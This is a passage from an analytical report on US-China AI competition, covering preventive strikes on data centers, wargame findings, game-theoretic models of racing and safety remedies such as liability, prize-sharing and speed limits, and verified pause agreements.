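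A government that expected China to dictate terms to it within a few years would be foolish to sell China the chips to do it in return for a quarter of the revenue. Supporters of the sales argue that Chinese companies that rely on American chips will have less reason to buy from Huawei, China's leading chip designer. If they are right, selling chips helps the United States stay ahead. So either American leaders do not expect a decisive shift in power soon, or they disagree about how to prevent one.

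China is still far behind in computing power. In *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (2026), the research group Epoch AI estimated that Huawei's site in Inner Mongolia, one of the largest in China, has about 7 percent of the computing capacity of the world's largest AI data center, Colossus 2 in Tennessee. China has plenty of energy, but Huawei makes far fewer chips than Nvidia, and its best chips are less energy-efficient. Comparing two sites does not measure the gap between the countries or show how much of it the controls caused.

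### How China has responded

China has mostly responded with trade measures of its own. In December 2024, a day after Washington tightened the chip rules, Beijing banned exports to the United States of gallium, germanium and antimony, which manufacturers use in chips and weapons. In 2025 it restricted exports of rare earths, for which most of the world depends on China, but suspended some of the restrictions after Trump and Xi met that autumn. It has also pressed Chinese companies to buy domestic chips.

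In October 2026 China proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some that involve models, agents and computing clusters. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that the draft would cover running restricted models on computers abroad but would not cover foreigners' use of them through a website. Technology already public through open-source releases or research papers would be exempt. The commerce ministry said that most AI technology would remain freely exportable and that one aim was to prevent misuse. If the ministry's account is accurate, the draft is closer to ordinary bargaining leverage than to an attempt to hold the United States back.

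Nonviolent prevention can still lead to war. In 1941 the United States cut off oil to Japan, which imported most of its supply from America, to restrain Japanese expansion in Asia. Japan's leaders knew their fleet would run out of fuel, and they attacked in December while they could still fight. The embargo had given Japan a declining state's reason to fight, which is that waiting would leave it weaker. Chip controls differ because China can still make chips, buy some from abroad and improve its software, and its military can operate without H200s. But the more effective the controls are, the more China's position would resemble Japan's.

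### The data centers in the Gulf

In March 2026, Iran bombed Amazon data centers in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain during its conflict with the United States. Amazon is an American company with a large AI business, but that alone does not show that the bombing was the first battle over AI.

The circumstances point to other motives. The conflict was already under way, and the sites were large, valuable and hard to defend. They provide ordinary computing services to businesses and governments in the region. Knocking them out would hurt the Gulf states that host American forces and embarrass an American company, but it would do almost nothing to slow the training of the most advanced models, which happens mainly in the United States. Iran was also not close to winning an AI race, which makes it less likely that it attacked to keep its chances open.

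Iran's attack supports Mueller's warning that states could strike AI facilities in wars that have nothing to do with superintelligence. It also shows that a country doesn't need an advanced air force to reach a data center. American companies plan much bigger AI campuses in the Emirates, and if they begin to train their best models there, a similar strike could change the race even if the attacker didn't intend it to.

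A regional war could also draw in larger powers. Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang (2026), in *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk*, argue that researchers have focused on a war between the United States and China and neglected smaller wars. They estimate the danger of escalation by multiplying four rates: how often smaller wars occur, how often great powers get involved on opposing sides, how often that involvement escalates, and how often efforts to calm the crisis fail. Damage to a great power's AI infrastructure would most directly affect the second rate, because it would give that power a stake in a war it might otherwise stay out of.

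### A proposal to strike Chinese data centers

In *Superpowers and AGI*, published in August 2026, Stokes, who worked on national security in the Obama administration, considers what the United States should do if China made a surprise breakthrough and was about to reach AGI first. His options range from diplomacy, spying and cyberattacks to military strikes on the data centers that train and run the Chinese system, including strikes before China has finished it. He recommends that the Defense Department, the National Security Agency and other agencies work out what intelligence they would need to justify a strike, which sites they would hit with which weapons, and the risk of a general war. He also recommends preparing to reverse engineer or steal the technology if China gets it first.

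Stokes asks for planning and an exercise, and no government has adopted the idea as policy. OECD's *US Think Tank Proposes Military Strikes on Chinese AI Data Centers* (2026), an AI-generated entry in a public database of AI incidents, records it as a possible source of harm and notes that nothing has happened. William Hartung, an arms analyst at the Project on Government Oversight, said that attacking data centers over how China might use them in the future would be "the height of recklessness".

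The proposal illustrates the motive that Burdette and Demelash found most dangerous, because the United States would be a leader attacking to prevent a rival from overtaking it. In the earlier examples, where the harm from a nuclear war was ten times the value of the whole prize, a 5 percent chance of one was enough to deter a country that had fallen behind. A leader about to lose its monopoly would accept up to 7 percent. Those numbers are only illustrative, but they show why a government horrified by the prospect of nuclear war could still consider such an attack.

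Stokes's own analysis weakens the case for an attack. If it is uncertain whether AGI can be turned into wealth and military power, a Chinese breakthrough might shift power only a little, and the United States would have fought a nuclear-armed country for little gain. CNAS also notes that AGI may arrive without a clear, observable moment, in which case an attacker would have to guess when to strike.

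Preventive war over AI also faces large practical obstacles. According to *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. Intelligence about the other side's progress would rarely be good enough to justify starting a war. By comparison, when Israel attacked in Syria, it had to destroy only one building and had photographs of the inside.

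### What players have chosen in exercises

Governments have not yet faced an imminent AGI breakthrough, but an exercise at RAND has simulated one. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes six runs of the exercise, called Two Moonshots. A simulated national security adviser leads the participants, who have to recommend a course of action to the president. They first learn that the Chinese Communist Party has decided to spend $200 billion on reaching AGI within 12 months. In the second turn, a leading American company says it has crossed a threshold it regards as AGI and asks the government for direct support.

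The participants spent much of their time discussing whether to believe either claim. Many wanted to invest more in American AI, relax energy regulations and give companies access to sensitive or even classified data. They also wanted the government to be able to judge quickly whether being first would bring a lasting advantage.

Their answers to that last question shaped what they were willing to do. Those who thought AGI would give a strong first-mover advantage favored more aggressive action, taken faster than the government's normal procedures allow. Those who worried most about falling behind China wanted to counter Chinese progress or speed up American progress. Those who worried most about safety were prepared to give up some of the American lead for an understanding with China. Predd and colleagues do not recommend a military strike in their summary, although some participants considered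 options that could have made a crisis with China less stable.

The pattern supports both theories. People who focused on the shared danger favored cooperation, and people who focused on shifting power favored taking risks to prevent the shift. The result is consistent with Clark's worry that the leaders most impressed by AGI would be the most likely to attack, but the exercise did not test that. It showed only that belief in a big advantage made people more aggressive, which could mean spending more rather than attacking.

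Axios' *Seeing the future of AI — through a board game* (2025) describes another exercise, a game in which teams usually play the American and Chinese governments and leading technology companies. The game's developers reported that companies tended to race, stressing safety to governments but often neglecting it internally. In their account, governments that thought they were falling behind sometimes took military action to stop the leader from deploying "radically transformative AI". The developers have become more concerned about this over time.

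RAND's participants start at the beginning of a crisis, with a year to go and the American side apparently ahead, while the board game's players play through the whole race. Some of them reach a point where the leader is about to deploy a system that will decide the race, which is when Fearon's model predicts an attack is most likely. But a player who bombs a data center in a game will not face a nuclear response, and may find bombing it more interesting than accepting defeat. The game is therefore better evidence about when an attack becomes tempting than about how often a real government would carry one out.

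### Whether China is racing

American leaders have less reason to fear a sudden shift in power if China is not trying to bring one about. Beijing's plans mostly concern using AI throughout the economy. The government's "AI Plus" plan of August 2025 sets adoption targets for AI devices and agents of more than 70 percent by 2027 and more than 90 percent by 2030. If China expected one system to shift the balance of power within a few years, it would probably put its scarce chips into building that system instead.

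Chinese companies are more ambitious than their government appears to be. DeepSeek's founder has said that AGI is the company's goal, and in 2025 Alibaba's chief executive described superintelligence as the eventual aim. CNAS considers four interpretations of China's approach and concludes that it is a messy, still-developing mix of all four.

Rendall and colleagues note that neither country has the level of secrecy and technology controls that marked the race for nuclear weapons. China's October draft is a small step in that direction, but it exempts open-source technology. Developers such as Moonshot still publish the weights of powerful models, and a government that expected those models to bring a decisive advantage would hardly let a company give them away. But publishing weights is also a sensible way for a company that is behind to win users, so Beijing's attitude could change if a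 Chinese developer took the lead.

Rendall and colleagues quote researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh's conclusion that the story of a Chinese race for superintelligence and lasting dominance is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". They add that much of the lobbying comes from the technology industry, and compare it with past cases in which groups with inside information and something to gain exaggerated foreign threats. These points are a good reason to distrust the story's sources, but they do not show that the story is false.

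Chinese statements are no more reliable as evidence, because a country racing in secret would also have good reason to say encouraging things. For example, a commentary published by CISS, a security research center at Tsinghua University in Beijing, says that no major power wants to fall behind in AI, argues that AI's dangers cross borders, and calls for AI safety to be part of high-level talks with the United States.

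China's visible behavior fits a government that wants to keep up and benefit from AI better than one making an all-out attempt to reach superintelligence first. A secret project is difficult to rule out, though China's shortage of chips limits how large it could be. The evidence that the United States is racing is more public. A congressional commission recommended a program modeled on the Manhattan Project in 2024, and Rendall and colleagues quote President Trump's slogan "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!". A Chinese official who believed in superintelligence could easily conclude that the United States was seeking dominance.

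### What the absence of an attack shows

China has the clearest motive for an attack under the shifting-power explanation, because it is behind, American spending on data centers is enormous, and American leaders talk openly about winning the AI race. China has retaliated with export bans and talked with Washington about AI, but there is no sign that it has tried to destroy an American project.

How much four years without an attack counts against the preventive-war theory depends on how likely the theory made an attack. Suppose it implies a 1 percent chance each year while a decisive shift in power still seems distant. Four years without an attack would then be about 96 percent likely if the theory were right, and almost certain if it were wrong. Someone who started out giving the theory a 50 percent chance of being right should now give it 49 percent. If the theory instead implied a 20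 percent chance each year, because leaders already feared a decisive shift, four years without an attack would be only 41 percent likely, and the same person should give the theory a 29 percent chance.

The lack of attacks on AI projects is weak evidence of what a government would do if it saw a rival close to a breakthrough. It is stronger evidence that governments don't yet see any rival as that close. Israel struck Iraq's Osirak reactor before it could start operating, and destroyed the Syrian reactor when it was nearly complete. If AI follows that pattern, an attack would come late, when the government that felt threatened had concrete evidence and little time.

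*Superintelligence Strategy* presents MAIM as a description of how the AI powers already behave. The absence of attacks is consistent with successful deterrence, but deterrence should also make the leader hold back. American companies are instead building as fast as they can, and neither Washington nor Beijing has publicly made a policy of threatening to sabotage the other's AI projects. Root, by contrast, predicts mutual sabotage. Mutual export restrictions are a mild version of that, and nothing worse has come to light so far.

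A period without war can also be very dangerous. No Cold War proxy war became a direct war between the great powers, and Kempkey and colleagues attribute this to governments successfully managing, sometimes only barely, a danger that was always high. They credit, among other things, direct communication and having hours to make decisions. Governments that relied on faster AI systems in a crisis could lose some of that time.

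Sabotage might also have happened without anyone knowing. The computer worm Stuxnet, which experts widely attribute to the United States and Israel, wrecked around a thousand of Iran's uranium centrifuges in 2009 and 2010. Inspectors saw workers removing the machines but did not know why, and the worm became public only after it spread to computers outside the enrichment plant. Tampering with an AI training run could stay hidden for just as long.

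## Remedies for too little safety

In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, a racing company has no reason to slow down, because delay hurts its chance of winning and most of the added safety goes to its rivals. A remedy can make delay less harmful to the company or make the company take more of the total safety benefit into account. A speed rule that applies to every company does both, because no company falls behind and each benefits from its rivals' delay as well as its own.

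### Limiting everyone's speed

The best common rule in Gan's model lowers the chance of a catastrophe from 75 to 6 percent. If only one company keeps to the pace the rule sets, the chance is 57 percent.

Even a mild rule for every company lowers the chance of a catastrophe more than extreme restraint by one. If a rule could delay the end of the takeoff by at most a year, the best one would cut capability research from 50 to 7.7 percent of each company's computing power, and the chance of a catastrophe would be 47 percent. That is ten percentage points lower than if one company alone nearly stopped its capability research, and no company would fall further behind the others.

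Rivals might not slow down if one company shows restraint. In Gan's main scenario, they slow down somewhat if the restraint is large. But if the prize were smaller relative to what each company keeps whether or not it wins, a little restraint by one company would make the others speed up slightly. This is because their odds of winning would move closer to even, where a further head start improves those odds most.

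A rule that sets only a minimum for safety research reduces the risk much less than a limit on speed, because companies still gain as much from getting ahead. Requiring every company to spend 25 percent of its computing power on safety would lower the chance of a catastrophe only from 75.0 to 53.6 percent.

### Making unsafe deployment expensive

Liability makes a company pay for the harm it does to others. Ordinary lawsuits cannot do this for the worst catastrophes, because there might be no court left to sue in, and a company cannot pay more than it owns. In Gan's model, a company already loses everything it has in a catastrophe, so the threat of a lawsuit would give it no extra reason to be careful.

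In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, David Tan proposes requiring developers to deposit capital with an independent custodian before deploying AGI. A developer that deployed without an independent safety certificate would forfeit the deposit, whether or not anything went wrong.

The size of the deposit matters. In the earlier example of Tan's model, deployment costs 1, the system has a 50 percent chance of being safe, and each of the two rivals loses 10 in a catastrophe. Each rival wants to deploy first if the prize exceeds 2. Together they gain from deployment only if the prize exceeds 22, because both of their expected losses count. Tan shows that a liability of 20, twice one rival's loss, makes a rival wait until the prize reaches 22. The liability has to cover both losses because a rival's own loss still drops out of its comparison.

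The table applies Tan's formulas to liability and to sharing the prize with the loser.

| Remedy | A rival deploys first if the prize is worth more than |
|---|---|
| None | 2 |
| The loser gets a quarter of the prize | 4 |
| Liability of 10 | 12 |
| Liability of 20 | 22 |
| The loser gets about 45 percent of the prize | 22 |
| Liability of 9, and the loser gets a quarter | 22 |

Under Tan's formula, a developer pays the liability only if its system turns out to be unsafe, which happens half the time here. If an uncertified developer always forfeited its deposit, as in the written proposal, a deposit of 10 would be enough. However, the formula includes only the two rivals' losses. If a catastrophe also caused 100 in losses to everyone else, the liability would have to be 120.

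Tan acknowledges that nobody could deposit twice the cost of a global catastrophe. A smaller deposit would still make a rival wait longer, and a regulator could base the amount on survivable disasters, such as the failure of critical infrastructure. Tan expects this to reduce the worst risks too, because a developer cannot tell in advance how bad a failure would be. But a developer that expected AGI to bring total dominance might consider the deposit worth paying.

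### Sharing the prize

Sharing the prize lowers the gain from being first. In the example above, the loser must get about 45 percent of the prize to prevent a race. If each rival would lose 100 in a catastrophe instead of 10, the loser must get 49.5 percent. Smaller shares do little in Tan's model, because even a modest gain from going first is enough to start the race. With an exactly equal split, neither rival would want to go first, since the other would get as much without paying for deployment. Tan regards some excess delay as a useful margin for error, because people could make up for a late start but not for a global catastrophe.

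Partial sharing works much better in Gan's model. By its formulas, if the three companies split half of the prize equally and competed for the rest, the chance of a catastrophe would fall from 75 to 49 percent. If they split all of it, the chance would be 12 percent. Companies in the model can make themselves safer by slowing down, so they slow down as soon as winning matters less.

Tan suggests using a "windfall clause", an idea that Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues developed in 2020. In their version, AI companies promise to give away part of any extremely large profits for the benefit of humanity. This would shrink the winner's prize without compensating the loser. In Tan's example, the winner would have to give away about 91 percent to have the same effect as leaving the loser 45 percent. Both arrangements also depend on the winner keeping its promise after winning.

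### Publishing capability research

In Gan's model, companies would slow to the pace a common rule would set if every company immediately published its findings about capabilities. They would all work from the same frontier, so none could get ahead.

Free-riding also disappears, because one company's research then accounts for a third of the speed and a third of the danger. The company therefore weighs the two in the same proportion as the whole industry would.

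This result depends on the assumption in Gan's model that three companies publishing everything advance no faster than each would alone. Real companies would probably get further with the same computing power if they stopped repeating each other's work, so sharing could speed up frontier progress even if it weakened their desire to win.

Real releases also fall short of Gan's ideal. Late publication and private research would restore part of the contest. Published findings also reach foreign rivals, which Gan's model leaves out.

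### Cheaper computing power

Governments could also influence a race by changing the price of computing power. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager, 2023) models companies that buy computing power and divide it between safety and performance. Better performance improves a company's chance of winning but can make its system harder to keep safe.

Whether cheaper computing power improves safety depends on how quickly safety becomes harder as performance rises. Suppose a company has 4-to-1 odds of avoiding a disaster, and lower prices lead it to use four times as much computing power on both safety and performance. In one version of the model, each doubling of performance halves the odds that a given amount of safety work would achieve, so the odds stay at 4 to 1. If safety gets harder more slowly than that, the odds improve, for example to about 5.7 to 1. If it gets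 harder faster, they might fall to about 2.8 to 1, and a higher price would then make everyone safer.

A government could instead subsidize one company. Jensen and colleagues find that a large enough subsidy can make a disaster arbitrarily unlikely, because rivals can no longer compete and the favored company can use its cheap computing power for safety. The result assumes that the company wants only to win. A company that also valued getting advanced AI sooner might keep rushing even without rivals.

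A modest subsidy can do harm, because the rivals are still close enough to catch up by cutting corners. Even subsidizing the more safety-conscious company can backfire, because its careless rival may respond by taking more risks. By contrast, a careful company lowers its standards less when its rival gets the subsidy. Jensen and colleagues find that subsidizing the careful company is reliably better only if the winner alone can cause a disaster and the company's rivals think safety is almost effortless. They tested these conclusions by computer on many combinations of numbers but did not prove them, so there could be exceptions.

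Jensen's own summary, *Compute pricing and the AI safety tax*, concludes that changing prices alone does not look especially promising. Discounts for companies that pass a safety audit would probably work much better, because a company would have to meet the safety standard before it could spend the discount on performance.

Governments can also pay for safety work directly. In the earlier example of the travel agencies, based on Tsoy's model, the provider would have lost $2 million on safety training that was well worth its cost to the industry. A subsidy of a little over $2 million would make the training profitable for the provider. The government could raise the money by taxing the agencies, which would still be better off than without the training.

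### When weak standards backfire

Safety standards can make AI less safe if they are too weak and apply to the wrong company. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) studies a developer that builds a general-purpose model and a specialist that adapts it for a particular use, such as medical screening. The developer works on safety first, then the specialist adds to it. They share the revenue, which rises with the safety of the finished product.

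In the paper's simplest example, revenue equals the final safety level, and each company's cost is the square of the safety it adds. If the developer and the specialist split the revenue equally without regulation, each adds 0.25, the product reaches a safety level of 0.50, and each earns a profit of 0.1875. The developer has a reason to add safety because the specialist would still add only 0.25 if the developer added none.

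Suppose a regulator requires the specialist's product to reach a safety level of 0.49. The developer can do nothing and leave the specialist to do all the safety work. Safety then falls from 0.50 to 0.49, while the developer's profit rises to 0.245 and the specialist's falls to about 0.005. If the two can renegotiate their revenue split, the developer does almost as much work as it did before the requirement and takes 88 percent of the revenue, but the product's safety still reaches only 0.49.

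The standard backfires because it guarantees the developer that the specialist will do the safety work. It cannot backfire if it is at least as high as the safety level the companies would have reached without it. Regulating both companies can also help. If the developer has to reach 0.5 and the finished product has to reach 1, safety doubles and each company's profit rises to 0.25. An informal agreement could not have achieved this, because once the developer had done its share, the specialist would have added only 0.25 more. Laufer and colleagues point out that companies may therefore have a selfish reason to ask for regulation.

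Unlike Laufer and colleagues, Tsoy does not find that minimum standards backfire, and attributes the difference partly to modeling competition among the specialists. Timing probably matters too. In Laufer and colleagues' model, the companies agree on how to split the revenue before they invest, so the developer can invest less without losing its share. Tsoy's provider negotiates its fees after doing its safety work, so it earns less from a less safe model. A regulator worried about backfiring might therefore look at how AI companies write their contracts. In Tsoy's model, very strict standards could instead slow AI adoption or drive the provider out of the market. Neither model covers catastrophic risks in a race between developers.

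### If the wish to win drives the race

Liability mainly corrects free-riding, and sharing the prize mainly weakens the contest. Which works better depends on how dangerous the technology is. The table gives the chance of catastrophe in Gan's main scenario and in the one where racing at full speed carries a 25 percent chance of catastrophe.

| What changes | Main scenario | Less dangerous scenario |
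|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 75% | 25% |
| Each company counts all three companies' losses | 33% | about 8% |
| Speed no longer helps win the prize | 12% | about 10% |
| A common rule limits everyone's speed | 6% | 4% |

In the main scenario, removing the contest does much more good than correcting free-riding, but in the other it does slightly less. The common rule does best in both, so a government that did not know which scenario it was in would have a strong reason to prefer it.

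Safety standards and subsidies for safety research leave the contest untouched, so Gan's companies cancel part of the benefit by speeding up.

Large enough liability could outweigh the pressure to race, since companies that had to cover the public's losses as well as their own would slow almost to the pace a common rule would set. But liability works only if someone can make the company pay, and the damages that would deter it most are the hardest to collect.

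### Who could enforce the remedies

Most of these remedies need an authority or agreement that can bind every competitor, which the voluntary White House accord cannot do. Tan assumes that a regulator exists, and Tsoy assumes perfect enforcement. Tan expects even a serious accident to change little unless it leads governments to adopt measures such as liability or prize-sharing.

The companies would have trouble replacing government action with their own agreement. Rivals that jointly limited their research could face antitrust claims, and Gan does not argue that exempting them from antitrust law would be harmless. Each company would also be tempted to race in secret. Subsidies for safety research are a partial exception, because a government can fund them without anyone else's consent.

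A national government can bind its own companies but not foreign ones. Jensen and colleagues note that countries may regulate too lightly because they want to outcompete their rivals. Gan's companies are all in one country, but the same formulas can be applied to an American rule that doesn't bind a foreign company. If two of the three companies kept to the common rule's pace while the third, based abroad, continued at full speed, the chance of a catastrophe would be about 40 percent, and the foreign company would have about a 96 percent chance of winning the prize. Its lead would be large enough to let it slow down too, but nothing would oblige it to. Few governments would put their own companies in that position without some assurance about what the foreign one would do.

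## Remedies for shifting power, and where the two sets conflict

A rule that slowed every American company would not reassure a Chinese government that feared what Washington might do with a safe and very powerful AI. Remedies for that fear have to change the rival's reasons for attacking. In the earlier preventive war example, attacking was worth 4 to the declining state and waiting was worth 2.8. Any one of the changes in the table would have prevented the attack.

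| Remedy | What it changes | In the example | Peace requires |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow the shift or make it smaller | Rise in the rival's chance of winning in one period | 20 points | About 7 points or less |
| Make promises credible | Declining state's share of each later prize | A fifth | A third |
| Make an attack likelier to fail | Declining state's chance of winning now | 50% | 38% or less |
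| Make an attack costlier | Cost of war to the declining state | 1 | 4 or more |

In the RAND collection by Kreps and colleagues, Karl Mueller sorts the ways to avert an attack on AI projects into three strategies. Denial makes an attack likely to fail, for example by hardening or hiding facilities. Punishment threatens retaliation, but the threat is hard to make believable when an attack is small or the attacker can deny it. Reassurance makes peace more attractive, for example through transparency or shared technology. Sharing technology would also reduce the shift in power, because a rival that receives the leader's advances does not fall as far behind.

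### Promising not to use an advantage

Patell and Guest ask how the United States could convince its rivals that it would not threaten their survival even if AI gave it the power to do so. They argue that trying is in the country's own interest, because a preventive war would be terrible for the United States even if it won.

They identify two obstacles to a US promise of restraint. The power-shift problem is that the promise has to hold after the United States becomes much stronger. A $1 trillion penalty would hurt an economy ten times the size of today's only a tenth as much, and a country that dominated all others might not care what they thought of it. The type-shift problem is that intentions change. Leaders who sincerely meant to show restraint might leave office, or might find overwhelming power more tempting than they expected.

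A government can make itself believed by sending a costly signal, an action in which it gives up enough to reveal its intentions or change its incentives. Patell and Guest model four kinds, and a simple example shows how the models work. Suppose a rising state is about to gain a decisive strategic advantage. If its rival attacks first, each side loses 4. If the rising state later uses that advantage to dominate the rival, the rival loses 20. An aggressive rising state would gain 30 from domination and a restrained one would gain nothing, but the rival cannot tell which kind it faces.

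| Signal | Example | When the state pays | Does it prevent domination? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tying hands | A public promise | Only if it breaks the promise | Yes, if breaking it costs at least 30 |
| Sunk cost | Money spent now on making AI obey limits | Now, whatever it does later | No |
| Installment cost | A commitment to keep funding that work | Later, whatever it does | No |
| Reducible cost | A deposit with a third party | Now, with a refund if it keeps the promise | Yes, if the deposit is at least 30 |

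Sunk and installment costs fail as signals of restraint because an aggressive state wants to avoid an early war even more than a restrained one does. A restrained state would give up as much as 4 to prevent it, while an aggressive state would give up as much as 34, because peace also gives it the chance to dominate. The rival therefore learns nothing from seeing a state bear these costs.

A large enough penalty for breaking the promise can work, but reputation alone is unlikely to provide one. American voters might not punish a president who broke a promise to an adversary if the country gained from it. Patell and Guest suggest keeping a large number of American AI chips in a country where Washington has little control. American companies could use the chips remotely, and the host could seize or destroy them if Washington broke its word. A cash deposit with a fixed refund date would be weaker,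 because an aggressive government could wait for the refund and then break its promise.

The United States could also try to make domination impossible, which Patell and Guest call a foreclosure guarantee. It might build AI systems that refuse to help violate another country's sovereignty, or weapons that can fire only after an enemy attacks. Rivals would have to verify that these limits worked and that no unrestricted systems existed in secret. Even an AI that refused to design weapons might make scientific discoveries that led to them, or help build a successor without the limits. Each side would also favor weapon restrictions that it secretly knew how to get around. A missile that disables itself when it crosses a certain border is simpler, since it only has to detect its location.

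Punishment could also be automatic, so that a first strike would lock or destroy some of the attacker's own AI systems or weapons. Under the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran, UN sanctions would similarly return after a complaint unless the Security Council voted to keep them lifted. Britain, France and Germany used this mechanism in 2025. Automatic punishment is riskier when the trigger is a military attack, because a rival might fake evidence of one.

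The rival may not need complete reassurance. In the example, it loses 4 by attacking and 20 if it is dominated, so it should attack only if it thinks the chance of domination is above 4/20, or 20 percent. Suppose it puts the chance that a decisive advantage is possible at 50 percent, the chance that the United States would get one at 60 percent, and the chance that Washington would abuse it at 80 percent. The combined chance is 24 percent, so the rival attacks. Restraint measures would keep the peace if they lowered the chance of abuse from 80 to below 67 percent. If the rival were certain that the United States would gain a decisive advantage, the measures would have to lower the chance of abuse to below 20 percent.

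Modest steps might therefore be worth taking now. Patell and Guest suggest giving Congress more say over first strikes and covert action, appointing officials with a record of restraint, and writing respect for sovereignty into the documents that tell AI systems how to behave. Reassuring rivals would become harder as American AI improved, because they would grow surer that an advantage was possible and that the United States would get it. If both of those chances rose to 90 percent, Washington would have to bring the chance that it would abuse the advantage below about 25 percent. Tighter rules for secret weapons programs could also alarm rivals, who might take them as a sign that new weapons were coming.

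### Making an attack pointless

Frelinger and Mueller's AGI Rideout strategy relies on resilience and defenses against AI-enabled attacks, rather than trying to win the race or slow it. It draws on developments that stabilized the Cold War nuclear rivalry.

*Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* proposes adding a formal American and Chinese commitment not to attack each other's AI progress. It argues that MAIM reverses the logic of nuclear deterrence. Peace during the Cold War rested on each side's ability to retaliate after a first strike, but under MAIM states must be ready to strike first. The paper expects AI's benefits to arrive gradually and unevenly, so that neither side faces a sudden, complete defeat. If that is right, resilience and keeping pace would be enough. If AI did bring a sudden leap, protecting data centers would not reassure a rival that feared the AI inside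 them.

In the RAND collection, Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe want to make military AI easier to distinguish from civilian AI. The two are so similar, they argue, that inspecting either would expose secrets about the other, which puts AI in a "dead zone" for arms control. They propose an "AI cartel" of leading states and companies instead of a universal treaty. Cartel members would make military systems recognizable through verifiable watermarks, separate hardware or special safety protocols. Companies might join because governments would pay more for compliant products, or because refusing would shut them out of valuable markets.

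The cartel could reduce the danger that one side mistakes an ordinary data center for a weapons project. It would help much less if the main fear was that the government could later turn a company's general-purpose system, trained for civilian customers, to military use. The incentives that attract leading companies to the cartel might also lead them to write standards that keep out smaller competitors.

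### A deal that sabotage would uphold

The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* combines a common limit with the threat of sabotage. It recommends Plan A, in which the United States and China delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Both would control the supply of new AI chips, trace the existing ones and move nearly all of them to data centers that the other side could audit. They would jointly raise a limit on AI capabilities, then pause in the mid-2030s at about the level of the best human experts.

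According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), whose author helped write the plan, inspectors could locate about 98.5 percent of existing chips. The planners assume that each side would hide the rest, and estimate that a secret project using them would take more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage. The deal therefore has to achieve its purpose within that time.

The threat of sabotage would discourage either side from growing stronger under the deal and then abandoning it. *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, a summary of an interview with Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project, describes a deal that, if broken, would result in the destruction of the computing power both countries have built since signing it. Each government could hold kill switches for the other's new data centers. Alternatively, the United States could build its new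 data centers in Mongolia and China could build its own in Canada, so that each could destroy the other's data centers without bombing the other's homeland.

This deals with the commitment problem more directly than MAIM does. Governments would agree in advance on what counts as a violation, and inspectors would check for violations, so nobody would have to guess when a rival's ordinary research had become a bid for dominance. Breaking the deal would also return both sides to roughly the computing power they had before, but neither could destroy what the other's researchers had learned in the meantime. Scher (2026) argues in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* that a lasting halt has to cover algorithms and data as well as computing power, because progress in one can make up for limits on another.

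Power could also shift without cheating. If AI made the American economy grow by 150 percent a year and the Chinese economy by 100 percent, the ratio of American to Chinese output would be about nine times as large after ten years. Plan A would address this by confining the fastest AI-driven growth to zones that all parties monitor.

The political obstacles may be harder to overcome than the technical ones. Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, objects that the AI 2040 plan goes from immature prototypes to worldwide enforcement in about three years. Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands all have leverage over the chip industry and would bargain for their own interests. NIPP (2026), a defense policy institute in Virginia, argues that China tends to take the benefits of agreements while avoiding their obligations, so regulation would hurt the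 United States more than China.

The planners think China would accept because it is behind and would gain from an enforced tie, but such a tie also gives Washington a reason to refuse. The AI Futures Project gives a covert project less than a 10 percent chance of success, which it considers too low to make one worth trying. A reader of its blog replied that China might sign and cheat anyway, just to slow the United States down. The reader didn't mention that the deal would slow China's open projects too, but the objection is still a reason not to judge cheating only by whether the secret project wins.

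### How long a pause could hold

Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, calculates how long two countries would voluntarily keep to a verified pause. In this model, the follower is six months behind and initially gets about four-fifths of its progress from learning what the leader has done. If the leader stops, there is less and less to learn, so the follower needs 12 months to catch up. The leader therefore has 12 months to discover a secret advance and restart its own program. But computing power keeps growing during the pause, so the later a country starts cheating, the faster it advances. After one year of pause the leader has 8.6 months to respond, and after two years it has 5.7.

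The table shows one country's payoffs in Gan's example, before the cost of monitoring.

| The country's choice | Rival pauses | Rival advances |
|---|---|---|
| Pause | 2.5 | 0.6 |
| Advance | 3.2 | 1.0 |

Without monitoring, each country does better by advancing, no matter what its rival does. If inspectors catch a cheater in time, the rival restarts and both get 1.0. A cheater who isn't caught gets 3.2. With a 32 percent chance of being caught, cheating is worth 0.32 × 1.0 + 0.68 × 3.2, or about 2.5, the same as keeping to the deal. Inspections can therefore deter cheating without being nearly certain to catch it.

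Inspections must intensify as the time to respond shrinks, and neither country will spend more than the 1.5 it gains from a mutual pause. In Gan's example, the required spending passes that limit when the response time falls below 6.9 months, which happens in month 19. Halving the cost of monitoring extends the pause to month 32, and doubling it rules out a deal from the start. Plan A's pause lasts five years, so it would need much cheaper monitoring or slower growth in computing power, which joint control of chips might provide.

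The payoffs are invented, so the dates are only illustrative. The model also treats any loss of the lead as decisive. In Gan's simulation, a follower that cheated throughout a 36-month pause would overtake the leader, but the leader would still finish first after restarting. The shrinking response time matters if the follower could do something decisive with a temporary lead.

A government might also want more protection than deterrence provides. At the 32 percent detection rate, a reckless rival that cheated anyway would succeed 68 percent of the time. By Gan's formula, lowering that success rate to 10 percent at the start of the pause would cost about three and a half times what either country would be willing to pay.

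### Where the remedies conflict

**Transparency.** Inspections help rivals slow down together, but what they reveal can also provoke an attack. Suppose a government will attack if it thinks the chance of domination is above 20 percent, and currently puts it at 15 percent. Inspections have a three-in-four chance of finding a modest program, which would lower its estimate to 5 percent, and a one-in-four chance of finding a system close to a breakthrough, which would raise it to 45 percent. Inspections therefore raise the chance of attack from zero to 25 percent. If the government had started at 25 percent and the two findings were equally likely, inspections would instead have cut the chance of attack from 100 to 50 percent.

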